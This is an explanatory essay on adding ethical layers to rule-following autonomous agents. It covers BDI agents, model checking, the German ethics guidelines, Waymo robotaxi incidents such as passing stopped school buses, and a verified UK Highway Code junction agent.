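# Adding an ethical layer to rule-following autonomous agents, and whether it earns trust

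## What an ethical layer is and why keeping the rules may not be enough

An ethical layer is a component that engineers add to an autonomous agent so that it evaluates its options by ethical principles as well as by rules. An autonomous agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions to achieve goals. Driverless cars are the familiar example, but researchers have also built ethical layers for aircraft, robots and homes. Nearly all of these layers are prototypes, and most date from before 2025.

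A driverless car is waiting at a red light when an ambulance comes up behind it with its siren on. There is no room to pull aside, and nothing is crossing. The rule is to stay behind the line until the light changes. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) gives a red light with an ambulance behind as a situation in which human drivers can use their discretion and go through. A car that can only apply the rule keeps blocking the ambulance until the light changes.

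A rule here is an explicit instruction from an authority about what to do in a stated situation. A principle is a general ethical requirement, such as avoiding harm to people, that a person or program must interpret in each case. The ethical layer is for cases where following the rule alone would lead to a bad decision.

### Where rules fall short

At the red light, a rule conflicts with a principle. Similar conflicts arise when a car could avoid a collision by briefly exceeding the speed limit, or make room for a fire engine by mounting the pavement. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, asked in a consultation whether automated vehicles should ever do either, and when they might edge forward through pedestrians. A UK government paper on self-driving vehicles lists a recommendation for a forum to work out how road rules should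 apply to automated driving.

To allow exceptions, the car would have to estimate the risks of obeying and disobeying a rule, and disobey only where that was safer overall, which Reed and colleagues call "far from trivial". Exceptions would also make the car less predictable. Other road users expect a driverless car to stop at a red light, and one that sometimes goes through may endanger people who counted on it to stop. Reed and colleagues cite Noah Goodall's finding that automated vehicles were 4.8 times more likely than human-driven ones to suffer a rear-end collision, probably in part because of where and when they stopped at junctions.

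Sometimes no rule applies. A highway code can cover horses and broken-down lorries and still have no rule for a rider leading a horse round a broken-down lorry. Weather, traffic and other people vary too much to write a rule for every situation. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey of attempts to program ethics into machines, describes the missing property as ethical completeness, meaning that the agent can deal ethically with every situation, not just those its designer anticipated. Principles don't guarantee completeness either, but a general principle has at least some bearing on a case nobody foresaw.

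Other rules apply but leave the judgement to the driver. British law makes it an offence to drive without "due care and attention" or without "reasonable consideration" for other people, and the standard for due care is a competent and careful driver. A car could obey the speed limit in thick fog and still fall below that standard. American traffic codes require a "reasonable and prudent" following distance, and D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) observe in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* that a developer has to turn this phrase into a number. The developer therefore makes the judgement long before the journey, without seeing the road.

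D'Amato and colleagues nonetheless think the law as a whole already contains the ethics a car needs. Besides the traffic code, it includes a duty of care to everyone else on the road, and courts recognise a defence of necessity. In *People v. Morris*, a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that the law cannot expect a citizen to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". From this wider law they derive three requirements, in order of priority: keep the duty of care to all road users, actively avoid harm, and follow the traffic code. Henry Prakken, a researcher in law and artificial intelligence whose work they discuss, similarly holds that legal and ethical requirements on the road almost completely coincide. If they are right, the conflict at the red light is between a traffic rule and other legal duties.

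This is a good reply to anyone who mistakes the traffic code for the whole of the law. It also limits rule-breaking, since D'Amato and colleagues find no justification for a car that exceeds an absolute speed limit merely because human drivers do. But the car has to decide beforehand whether breaking a rule is necessary, without the facts a court would have when ruling afterwards. And a ranking that puts the duty of care above the traffic code is already close to an ethical layer, with principles from case law instead of moral philosophy. The remaining disagreement is largely about who should supply the principles. Reed and colleagues want governments to consult citizens and then publish "ethical goal functions", formulas for scoring how well a manoeuvre serves safety and other aims.

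### How an agent chooses a plan, and what a proof covers

Many ethical layers work on belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. A belief is a statement that the program currently stores as true, such as "the light is green". A desire is a goal, and an intention is a plan the agent has committed to. The programmer supplies a library of plans, each with a triggering event or goal and a condition that the agent's beliefs must satisfy.

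The agent then runs a cycle. Sensor data update its beliefs. A new belief or goal triggers the plans that match it, and the agent discards any whose conditions fail. It picks one of the remaining plans, adopts it as an intention, carries out the next step, and starts again. Engineers usually add an ethical layer at the picking step, where it ranks the plans if several remain. Because the beliefs and plans are explicit, an engineer can trace afterwards why the car braked.

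The same explicitness allows proof. Model checking is an automatic search through every state of a model, which either establishes that a stated property always holds or turns up a counterexample. Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a set of lecture slides, uses an agent with just two plans: if you believe there is an obstacle, stop; if you believe there is a path, follow it. The property to prove is that whenever the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop. In the notation of temporal logic, where the box means "always":

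□ (believes obstacle → tries to stop)

The model checker searches four combinations of beliefs. If the agent believes in neither an obstacle nor a path, the property doesn't apply. If it believes only in a path, it follows the path, and the property still doesn't apply. If it believes only in an obstacle, it stops. If it believes in both, both plans apply, and the property holds only if the programmer gave stopping priority. Otherwise the model checker returns that combination as the counterexample. A careful person would spot the problem among four combinations, but real agents have far too many to check by hand.

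The proof covers only what the agent believes and tries to do, so if the camera misses a child in the road or the brakes fail, the car can satisfy the property and still hit the child. The property may also not be the right one, since somebody had to write it. Engineers separate verification, which shows that a system meets its specification, from validation, which shows that the specification is the one people wanted. In *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (2023), written by Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, Dennis argues that even systems whose ethical reasoning is correct by construction need validation, because people have to encode the ethical knowledge and can encode it wrongly. In an earlier survey, Nallur is more sceptical still about proofs over plans, which in his view assume a context that the designer has foreseen.

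### Kinds of moral agent, and where the ethics goes

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four categories that researchers in the field still use. An *ethical impact agent* merely has good or bad effects on people, like a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually as safety or security features, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount or a cockpit alarm that warns pilots they are too close to the ground. An *explicit ethical agent* processes ethical information about many situations and works out what to do when principles conflict. Moor describes it as acting from ethics, not merely according to ethics. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, and the standard example is a normal adult human.

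A car that keeps a safe distance because a programmer fixed that distance is an implicit ethical agent. Adding an ethical layer is an attempt to make the car an explicit one. Moor (2007) concedes in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* that the difference between the two may sometimes be only one of degree. Czyszczoń (2025) has since reassessed how useful the four categories are for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

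Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, prefer implicit ethical agents wherever they are sufficient, because the builders can examine the moral choices before anyone uses the machine. Explicit ethics is for settings too unpredictable or complex for that, and a city street seems to be one. Since an explicit ethical agent is not a full ethical agent, Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, hold its developer or deployer, not the machine, responsible for ensuring that it reasons ethically.

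Designers also have to decide where the ethical reasoning happens. Some layers only advise, while an ethical governor can block the actions that the rest of the system proposes or select among them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues designed a governor for military robots. It gathers evidence about a proposed use of lethal force, checks the proposal against prohibitions and obligations, and vetoes it if it fails any of these checks. In a global ethical system, ethical reasoning is part of every decision.

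A governor is small and separate, so a model checker can feed it every combination of ethical information and examine the choice it makes. But it can rank only the options that reach it from the systems beneath it, using the information that comes with them. Arkin's group acknowledged a "major assumption" that the robot could tell its targets apart accurately in the fog of war. Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, who wrote the 2023 position paper with Nallur and Dennis, object that safeguards fitted on top of an operating system leave room for unethical behaviour that nobody foresaw. They want the ethics inside the operating system, where all other code must comply with it. Dennis treats the choice as an engineering problem and says that some environments need ethical reasoning in every decision, while a governor with transparent rules may be enough in others.

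The principles can come from designers or from data, which *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) calls the top-down and bottom-up approaches. Designers who write the principles in can verify the system before release, but they have to reduce an abstract requirement such as "do no harm" to one fixed interpretation. A bottom-up system learns its principles from examples. In one system the paper describes, each example pairs a more ethical action with a less ethical one and includes whole-number scores for features such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy. The program then derives a general preference rule from the examples.

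Reed and colleagues argue that learning from driving data is harder to defend. Collisions are rare, so the data contain few examples of the situations that matter most. The data also show what drivers did but not the values behind it, and the resulting system cannot justify its choices to a court. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu go further, arguing that machine learning alone can never capture ethics, because ethical principles are statements and applying them requires reasoning about facts that no past data contain. The objection about justification does not apply to every learned system, though. GenEth, a program that learns from the judgements of professional ethicists, produces a principle that a person can read, and it can explain a decision by showing how two options compared on each duty.

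### The German guidelines

Designers who write principles in need to get them from somewhere, and a frequent source for cars is the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Germany's transport minister appointed the Commission, and a former constitutional judge, Udo Di Fabio, led its lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car-industry executives. It issued twenty guidelines. Later designs draw on these seven:

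| Guideline | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The primary purpose of automated driving is to improve safety for all road users. |
| 2 | Protecting individuals comes before all other utilitarian considerations. Licensing is justifiable only if the systems promise less harm than human drivers cause. |
| 5 | Vehicles should prevent accidents wherever practically possible, and their design should keep dilemmas from arising, for example through defensive driving. |
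| 7 | If danger is unavoidable, human life has top priority. The vehicle must accept damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to people. |
| 8 | A genuine dilemma, such as one life against another, depends on the actual situation, and nobody can program an ethically unquestionable answer to it. |
| 9 | In an unavoidable accident, the vehicle may not distinguish between people by age, gender or physical or mental constitution, or offset victims against one another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Those who create the risk must not sacrifice uninvolved people. |
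| 19 | In an emergency, the vehicle must reach a "safe condition" without human help. |

Guideline 7 is nearly specific enough to program. Guidelines 8 and 9 mostly restrict what an ethical layer may do. It can treat a dented bumper as less serious than a broken leg, but it should not decide which of two people to hit. The Commission's reasoning for guideline 8 also partly answers the lawyers' proposal. The Commission argues that a court may excuse a driver in hindsight, but that such verdicts are hard to turn into general instructions written in advance.

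An ethical layer that responds to every hard case by returning control to the driver does not satisfy guideline 19. Under guideline 17, designers should also make abrupt handovers virtually unnecessary. None of the twenty guidelines settles when a vehicle may break a traffic rule. Reed and colleagues note that a 2020 expert report for the European Commission addressed this question and recommended careful thought about the circumstances in which breaking a rule might be allowed.

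### Trust, trustworthiness and the claim under test

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that reliance. A smooth ride can lead people to trust a self-driving car with a poor planner, and the public may refuse a car with an excellent safety record. Charisi and colleagues therefore want society to have "the right amount of trust", and they say designers, users and regulators each need reassurance suited to them. Approval from such stakeholders, the people an agent affects or who must answer for it, does not remove the need to check the agent's behaviour. Dennis and Fisher reject the idea that stakeholders' sign-off on a list of values guarantees correct behaviour, after a smart home they had designed failed to act as they intended.

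The claim under test is that society "will likely only trust" autonomous systems known to have moral principles that guide and constrain their behaviour. Alves, Dennis and Fisher make this claim in *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions* to motivate adding an ethical agent to a car that already follows road rules. They cite Nallur, who makes the weaker claim that society "will likely be more willing to trust" such an agent. Nallur in turn cites *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), whose surveys measured moral approval and willingness to buy, not trust. Respondents approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives but preferred to ride in cars that would protect them. The claim grew stronger with each citation, but the surveys give it little support and, if anything, suggest that people can admire a principle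 and still be less willing to use a car that follows it.

The two wordings need different evidence. "Only if" makes principles a necessary condition, which would be refuted if large numbers of passengers willingly used driverless taxis without having heard anything about the ethics of the software. "More willing" needs a comparison. Researchers could show people the same car behaving in the same way, tell half of them that ethical principles guide it, and compare how willing each group is to ride in it or cross the road in front of it. The behaviour has to stay constant because a car with an ethical layer will also drive differently, and people may be responding to the driving. Given what Bonnefon and colleagues found, researchers should analyse pedestrians' answers separately from passengers', and they should give more weight to what people do in traffic than to what they say in surveys.

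Evidence about trustworthiness has to come from proofs, tests and incident records. An experiment could connect trust with trustworthiness by including a car whose ethical layer is faulty. If people trusted that car as much as one with a working layer, their confidence in the layer would be unwarranted.

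## Waymo's robotaxis: broken rules and situations the rules do not settle

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries paying passengers through American cities in driverless cars. Its incidents in 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of how often the rules themselves are the problem. In most of them, the cars broke a clear rule, and the remedy was better perception or better coding of the rule. An ethical layer would help much only in the few incidents where the cars seem to have followed the rules with a bad result, or where no rule quite covered the situation.

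### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a hinged arm with a stop sign. In Texas, approaching drivers must stop and stay stopped, a rule that leaves almost nothing to interpret.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off and then passing the extended stop arm. After a local television station showed video of the incident, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles. In its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA considered it highly likely that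 similar incidents had already happened, partly because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

In Austin, Texas, where the school buses carry cameras, the school district documented 19 more violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's schools recorded another six.

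*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the regulator, NHTSA, gives the cause. Waymo's cars already had features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 introduced the fault by changing how the cars predicted what other road users were about to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the way of the bus, or of another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path.

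Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. Between 5 and 17 November they updated every affected car so that it no longer put clearing the way ahead of staying stopped for a bus with flashing lights. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December and filed it on 10 December, for 3,067 vehicles. The company owns the whole fleet and had already updated it, so no car went back to a workshop. It reported 12 citations to NHTSA, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

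Austin's school district did not believe the correction had worked. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes a memo of 20 November in which the district's lawyer counted five violations since a letter from Waymo on 5 November. The lawyer demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could "guarantee its vehicles will comply with the law". Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of the cars in those five violations may not yet have had the update, but the violations continued, and the district's total reached 24 by mid-January, School Transportation News reported.

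In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December, NHTSA asked when, if ever, a Waymo car may pass a stopped school bus, what criteria the software or a remote assistant uses to decide, and how the software reached its decision in each incident. NHTSA also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to turn 24 violations into a rate.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. The board is a separate federal agency that investigates accidents. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to its remote assistance service, whose staff advise cars without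 driving them. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

This looks like a different failure from the one in the recall. The car had stopped correctly, and the November fix could not have protected it from a human's wrong answer.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo reported the software fix complete, so NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

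Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that the company also promised to answer NHTSA's questions and favoured further talks on how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time. A run of violations between November and March would be consistent with both NHTSA's count and Waymo's reply. The months without citations are encouraging, but they include the summer holidays, and a citation depends on somebody recording the car and reporting it.

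### An exception that went wrong

The law already required these cars to stay where they were, so no ethical layer was needed to decide what they should do. Waymo's correction was an ordinary reordering of two priorities. A strict rule against moving past a bus with its signals on would have had the same effect. In an agent with explicit plans, a model checker could find such a fault before release.

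The fault nonetheless raises a problem for ethical layers, because any component that can set a rule aside for a good reason can also do so when that reason doesn't exist. Waymo's engineers had programmed a consideration much like the one that favours going through a red light for an ambulance, and a mistaken prediction triggered it in front of children.

An ethical governor above Waymo's software could have vetoed the move if it had received the information that the bus's signals were on, but on 12 January it would have received the assistant's "No" instead.

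### Closed lanes and a police slowdown

Waymo's freeway incidents were also mostly clear breaches of the rules. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explained that its software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. The company restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began to return to freeways on 25 June. The new software recognised roadworks better, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it might be in a work zone.

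On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, when police slow the traffic behind them. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit, barring its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" and wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

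Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It also paused freeway rides in five operating areas, including some outside California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists them as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. By then, a video of the police incident had spread widely. According to Adelson (2026), in the Hebrew article *איבדו שליטה*, a local broadcaster later clarified that somebody had probably altered the clip, so it may not show the car's true speed. The department's concern, however, was that the car tried to pass at all, regardless of its speed.

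To handle closed lanes, a car mostly needs to recognise that they are closed. A traffic break is harder to recognise because no cone or sign marks it, so a driver has to understand what the patrol cars are doing. This is still a problem of perception, because once a driver understands the scene, the duty to obey the police determines what to do. Slowing down when roadworks are merely possible is the part of Waymo's June remedy closest to ethical judgement, and to the extent that Waymo achieved this, it used ordinary programming.

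### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child within two blocks of a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The child ran towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries, according to Waymo.

In NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened an investigation five days after the collision, officials asked whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the young pedestrians nearby. They did not allege a traffic offence, but the investigation also covers speed limits near schools and what the car did after the impact, so it could still find a broken rule. If it finds none, the car followed the rules and still hit a child, and the complaint is the same one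 a British court would make against a driver who was within the speed limit but not careful.

Better perception would probably have helped less here, since an SUV hides a child from a camera as well as from a person. But the car could have been designed to allow for the possibility that children might run out, and to slow down for that reason alone, as a careful driver does. How much to slow down is partly an ethical question, because someone has to weigh a possible injury to a child against delay to passengers and the risk of a rear-end collision.

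An ethical layer could do that weighing street by street, and the German guideline on defensive driving calls for something similar. Of Waymo's incidents, this one makes the strongest case for such a layer. But the layer could choose a slower speed only if the planning software offered one, and a simple rule, such as a very low speed limit near schools at drop-off time, might provide most of the benefit. The school districts in Austin and Atlanta had proposed a blunter rule because of the buses, asking Waymo to offer no rides while children were arriving or leaving (Education Week, 2026). NHTSA's notice does not give the car's speed, so we cannot tell from it whether a slower car would have missed the child.

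### A power cut, a flood and a police standoff

A Reuters photograph in Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* shows a Waymo car stopped in the road during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, but it doesn't show why the car stopped. If the traffic lights were out, California law already covered the situation, requiring drivers to treat the junction as an all-way stop and proceed in turn. A car that just waited would have been overcautious, and better coding of that rule would have got it moving.

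Stopping can also be the right response for a single car in difficulty, and it is one way to reach the "safe condition" that the German guidelines require. But it works badly if many cars stop at once in streets that fire engines need. An ethical layer inside each car would compare only that car's options, so a power cut seems to require a plan for the whole fleet.

Flooding is closer to a gap in the rules. In April 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to the figure it gave NHTSA, because the software might let a car slow down but still drive into standing water on a higher-speed road. Unless someone has closed the road, the rules give a driver little guidance beyond the general duty to take care. But no principles conflict, because the passenger, the company and everyone else want the car to stay out of the water. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and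 updated its maps as an interim remedy. A permanent remedy presumably depends on how well the car can judge standing water.

SlashGear's *Are Waymo Robotaxis Putting School Children At Risk?* gives one sentence to the clearest case with no rule, in which a Waymo car drove its passenger through the middle of a police standoff with a suspect in Los Angeles. If the police had not closed the street, the car was allowed to use it, though hardly any passenger would have wanted it to. A general principle of avoiding harm would give the car some reason to stay away, which the traffic code does not. But the car would first have to recognise a standoff, and if it could, a simple instruction to turn round might be enough.

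### The safety record

By Waymo's own count, its fleet is much safer than human drivers. Potter gives the company's figures as 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries and 95 per cent fewer serious crashes. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives earlier figures of 80 and 91 per cent, and 92 per cent fewer accidents involving pedestrians. By mid-2026 the cars had driven 170 million miles without a driver, according to Curry's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. If the figures are right, Waymo meets the German commission's condition for a licence. A city that banned the cars because of the school buses could then have more injuries, if people drove the same journeys themselves.

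These are Waymo's figures about its own product, and their accuracy depends on how closely its roads match those of the human drivers it chose for comparison. They also count crashes, which leaves out nearly everything that worried the Austin schools, since no bus violation in the recall ended in a collision. Human drivers pass stopped buses too, and Waymo's safety board considered how often this happens before deciding on the recall. The public filings do not include the number of stopped buses the cars encountered, which is needed to judge whether they handled them better or worse than people do.

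An average also does not show how a fleet differs from the same number of human drivers. Waymo's cars share software, so a fault can recur whenever one of them meets the same situation. Five cars entered the Phoenix roadworks on one day in April, and seven entered the Bay Area lanes on one day in May. The shared software also let Waymo correct more than 3,000 cars in twelve days, which no regulator could do with human drivers.

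None of this seems to have kept passengers away. Waymo carries more than half a million a week, according to Adelson, and has built its public image on crash statistics rather than moral principles in the software. That counts against the claim that society will trust only agents known to have such principles, at least if trust means willingness to ride. People outside the cars have been less happy with them. SlashGear describes one activist group in San Francisco that has disabled parked Waymo cars and another that wants a complete ban on robotaxis, with support from the local Teamsters union. The Austin schools demanded a guarantee of lawful driving and California's regulators want evidence that the cars can detect roadworks, but neither asked Waymo for an ethical layer.

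## A car agent that follows the UK Highway Code, with an ethical agent added

In most of Waymo's incidents a car broke a clear rule, so an agent that provably obeys the rules would help. Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021), in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, built a small one that follows three junction rules from the UK Highway Code. The same researchers designed an ethical agent to work beside it and recommend breaking a rule when obeying it would hurt somebody. The rule-following agent is a working program with proofs, but they published the ethical agent only as a design with two worked examples.

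### Three junction rules in temporal logic

The Highway Code is the official guide to using the roads in England, Scotland and Wales. According to its *Introduction*, rules worded with "MUST" or "MUST NOT" are legal requirements, and breaking one is an offence. Rules worded with "should" are advice, though a court can use a driver's failure to follow them as evidence of liability. Fourteen rules deal with junctions, and Alves and colleagues used the first three.

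| Rule | What the driver has to do | What the logical version is meant to express |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | Watch for other road users, give way to pedestrians who have started to cross, and wait for a safe gap. | If someone is crossing, give way. If nobody is crossing and there is a safe gap, enter. |
| 171 | Stop behind the line at a Stop sign and wait for a safe gap. | At a Stop sign, stay stopped until there is a safe gap. |
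| 172 | Give way to traffic on the main road at a Give Way sign or broken white lines. | On entering at such a sign or line, give way to the main road. |

They wrote the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The formula for giving way under rule 170 is:

□ (watch(AV, JC, RU) ∧ cross(RU, JC) → give-way(AV, JC))

AV is the autonomous vehicle, JC is the junction, and RU is a road user. The box means "always", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The formula means that at every moment, if the car is watching the junction for road users and one of them is crossing, the car gives way.

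The formula for entering the junction is less faithful to the Code. Rule 170 forbids drivers to join a road until there is a big enough gap. Under the formula, if the car is watching, nobody is crossing and there is a safe gap, then the junction must stay clear and the gap must stay open until the car enters. This puts no limit on the car when there is no gap, so a car that pulled straight out into traffic would satisfy it. The formula also constrains pedestrians, because someone stepping out at the last moment would make it false even if the car stopped for them. The printed formula for rule 172 has an "and" where, going by its description, it should have an "if". Read literally, it requires the car to be entering the junction at every moment.

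These slips do not undermine the proofs, because the model checkers checked separately written properties, including the missing ban on entering without a gap. But a model checker would not have caught the slips, so somebody has to compare the formula with the rule.

The researchers turned the rules into a program by chaining the parts of each rule together as BDI plans. The car watches for road users and stores what it perceives as beliefs. It must believe that nobody is crossing before the next plan checks for a gap, and it must believe there is a gap before it enters the junction. The program has one goal for junctions with only a Stop sign and another for junctions with a Give Way sign, so its log shows which rules it applied. An investigator could check a log like this, whereas NHTSA had to write to Waymo to ask how its software had reached its decisions about school buses.

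In an earlier paper on the same agent, *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher use "safe gap" for almost any situation in which a driver needs to take extra care at a junction, including crossing a box junction and waiting in a lane to turn. The agent does not work out how many metres or seconds make a gap safe. Another part of the car has to make that judgement, and the agent receives only the result.

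The Code has also changed since they translated it. Their version of rule 170 gives priority to pedestrians who have started to cross. Since January 2022, drivers should also give way to people waiting to cross a road that the driver is turning into (Which?, *New 2022 Highway Code changes*, 2022). The formula covers only people who are already crossing, so a car could satisfy it and still turn in front of someone waiting at the kerb. An engineer who notices the change can easily fix the formula.

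### What the thirty proofs cover

Alves and colleagues checked the agent's design and then its program, and all 30 properties held. They modelled the car and the junction as timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks attached, and proved 18 properties of the design with the model checker UPPAAL. They then wrote the agent in Gwendolen, a BDI language, and proved 12 properties of the program with another model checker, AJPF.

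The most important result about the design is that the car never enters the junction while a road user is crossing. Nine of the 18 properties, however, are only three distinct statements, each proved for one, two and three road users. One of the three, that a road user is either crossing or away from the junction whenever the car is watching, is nearly true by construction because the model gives road users only those two conditions. Four more properties confirm time limits that the researchers had written into the model, such as the car spending between zero and three time units watching for people. The Highway Code contains no such limits, and the researchers chose the numbers themselves because a program cannot wait for "a reasonable time".

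The proofs about the program concern its beliefs. They show that the car enters only when it believes there is a safe gap and no road user is in the way, and waits only when it believes someone is there and the junction is busy. The program's environment generates signs, people and gaps at random, and the model checker explores the possible outcomes. All 12 checks ran on a single layout, with one road user in a place the car might drive into and two out of its way. Each check took six to ten seconds.

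That speed depends on a very small world. The paper once calls the junction a 9 × 9 grid, but it lists only nine cells, in three rows of three. The researchers warn that model checking scales badly as the grid grows. Their agent has no speed or path, does not avoid collisions, and never meets another agent. There are no traffic lights either, although the ethical agent's examples depend on them. The researchers call the work a proof of concept and do not claim that their properties cover every possibility.

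The paper's plan of the system also includes a stage for stakeholders, which had not been built. A policymaker, for instance, might receive a counterexample from the model checker and decide that a rule about pedestrians needed rewording. This is one of the more practical suggestions in the paper, because it gives a regulator something to act on besides a general assurance that the software works.

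### An adviser that separates "must" from "should"

A year later, Dennis and Fisher returned to the Code with a tool that covers many more than three rules, called RoTRA (Rules of the Road Advisor). In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) went through all 307 rules by hand, set aside those that make no sense for a driverless car, such as the advice against tinted glasses in poor visibility, and wrote the rest as 313 rules in the programming language Prolog. The total went up because some rules of the Code needed several Prolog rules.

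The car sends RoTRA its beliefs, its intentions and a context, which is either standard driving or an emergency. A rule applies if its context matches and the car has sent every belief and intention in the rule. RoTRA returns the actions from all the rules that apply, each labelled "must" or "should". For example, if a car has driven out of fog with its fog lights on, RoTRA returns that it must turn them off and must drive with care and consideration for others. The car then decides what to do. In one test, RoTRA took about a thousandth of a second to reply.

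To test whether the labels made a difference, Collenette and colleagues ran two simulated cars through three situations: a traffic light, a slow vehicle to overtake, and a right turn across oncoming traffic. One car obeyed everything RoTRA returned. The other, called "morally bankrupt", obeyed only the "musts" and otherwise finished as fast as it could. Both cars stopped at red lights. But the morally bankrupt car stayed in the overtaking lane after passing the slow vehicle and turned right in front of oncoming traffic, and the researchers judged that it would have failed a driving test.

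The researchers describe this car as driving legally, strictly speaking, but that conflicts with the output of their own tool, RoTRA, which returns consideration for others as a "must". Driving without reasonable consideration is an offence. The car did not follow this duty because it had not been programmed with a definition of consideration, which the researchers considered too difficult to work out in the paper. They suggest that following the specific "shoulds" can often stand in for it. That seems right, since much of the decency that people might want to add through an ethical layer is already in the Code as advice, which a developer who programs only the legal minimum leaves out.

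RoTRA does not check for conflicts between rules. If a "must" conflicts with a "should", the car can follow the "must", but RoTRA does not rank two rules with the same label. It also omits an order of authority that the researchers noticed in the Code, in which a police officer's directions override temporary signs, which override permanent ones. Waymo's cars needed that order when the highway patrol slowed the traffic on Interstate 280.

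RoTRA was meant partly to earn trust. Without seeing the manufacturer's code, an outside body could test whether a car follows the advice. Collenette and colleagues concede that this moves the problem of trust from the car to the tool and the people who certify it. They also assume that the car reports its beliefs honestly, and mention Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently during emissions tests.

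### Four laws for an ethical agent

By then Alves, Dennis and Fisher had already proposed a second agent to decide when a rule should give way. In *First steps towards an Ethical Agent for checking decision and behaviour*, which they presented at a workshop in 2020, they argue that obeying the Highway Code is often not a sufficient answer to someone who accuses a driver of acting unethically. Their starting point was an agent for unmanned aircraft that could set aside the rules of the air to save lives. For the car they wrote four laws modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics:

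1. The car's agent takes no action that it believes may harm a road user.
2. It strictly follows the junction rules, unless doing so conflicts with law 1.
3. It obeys the ethical agent, unless an order conflicts with laws 1 and 2.
4. The ethical agent warns the human driver if every available action breaks one of the other laws.

In one example illustrating the laws, a distracted pedestrian is on a crossing while the light is green for the car. The car should go, to avoid holding up traffic, but going might hurt the pedestrian, so the car follows the ethical agent's suggestion and brakes. If a queue of fast cars is close behind, braking may also hurt someone. Every option then breaks a law, and the ethical agent orders the car to return control to the driver.

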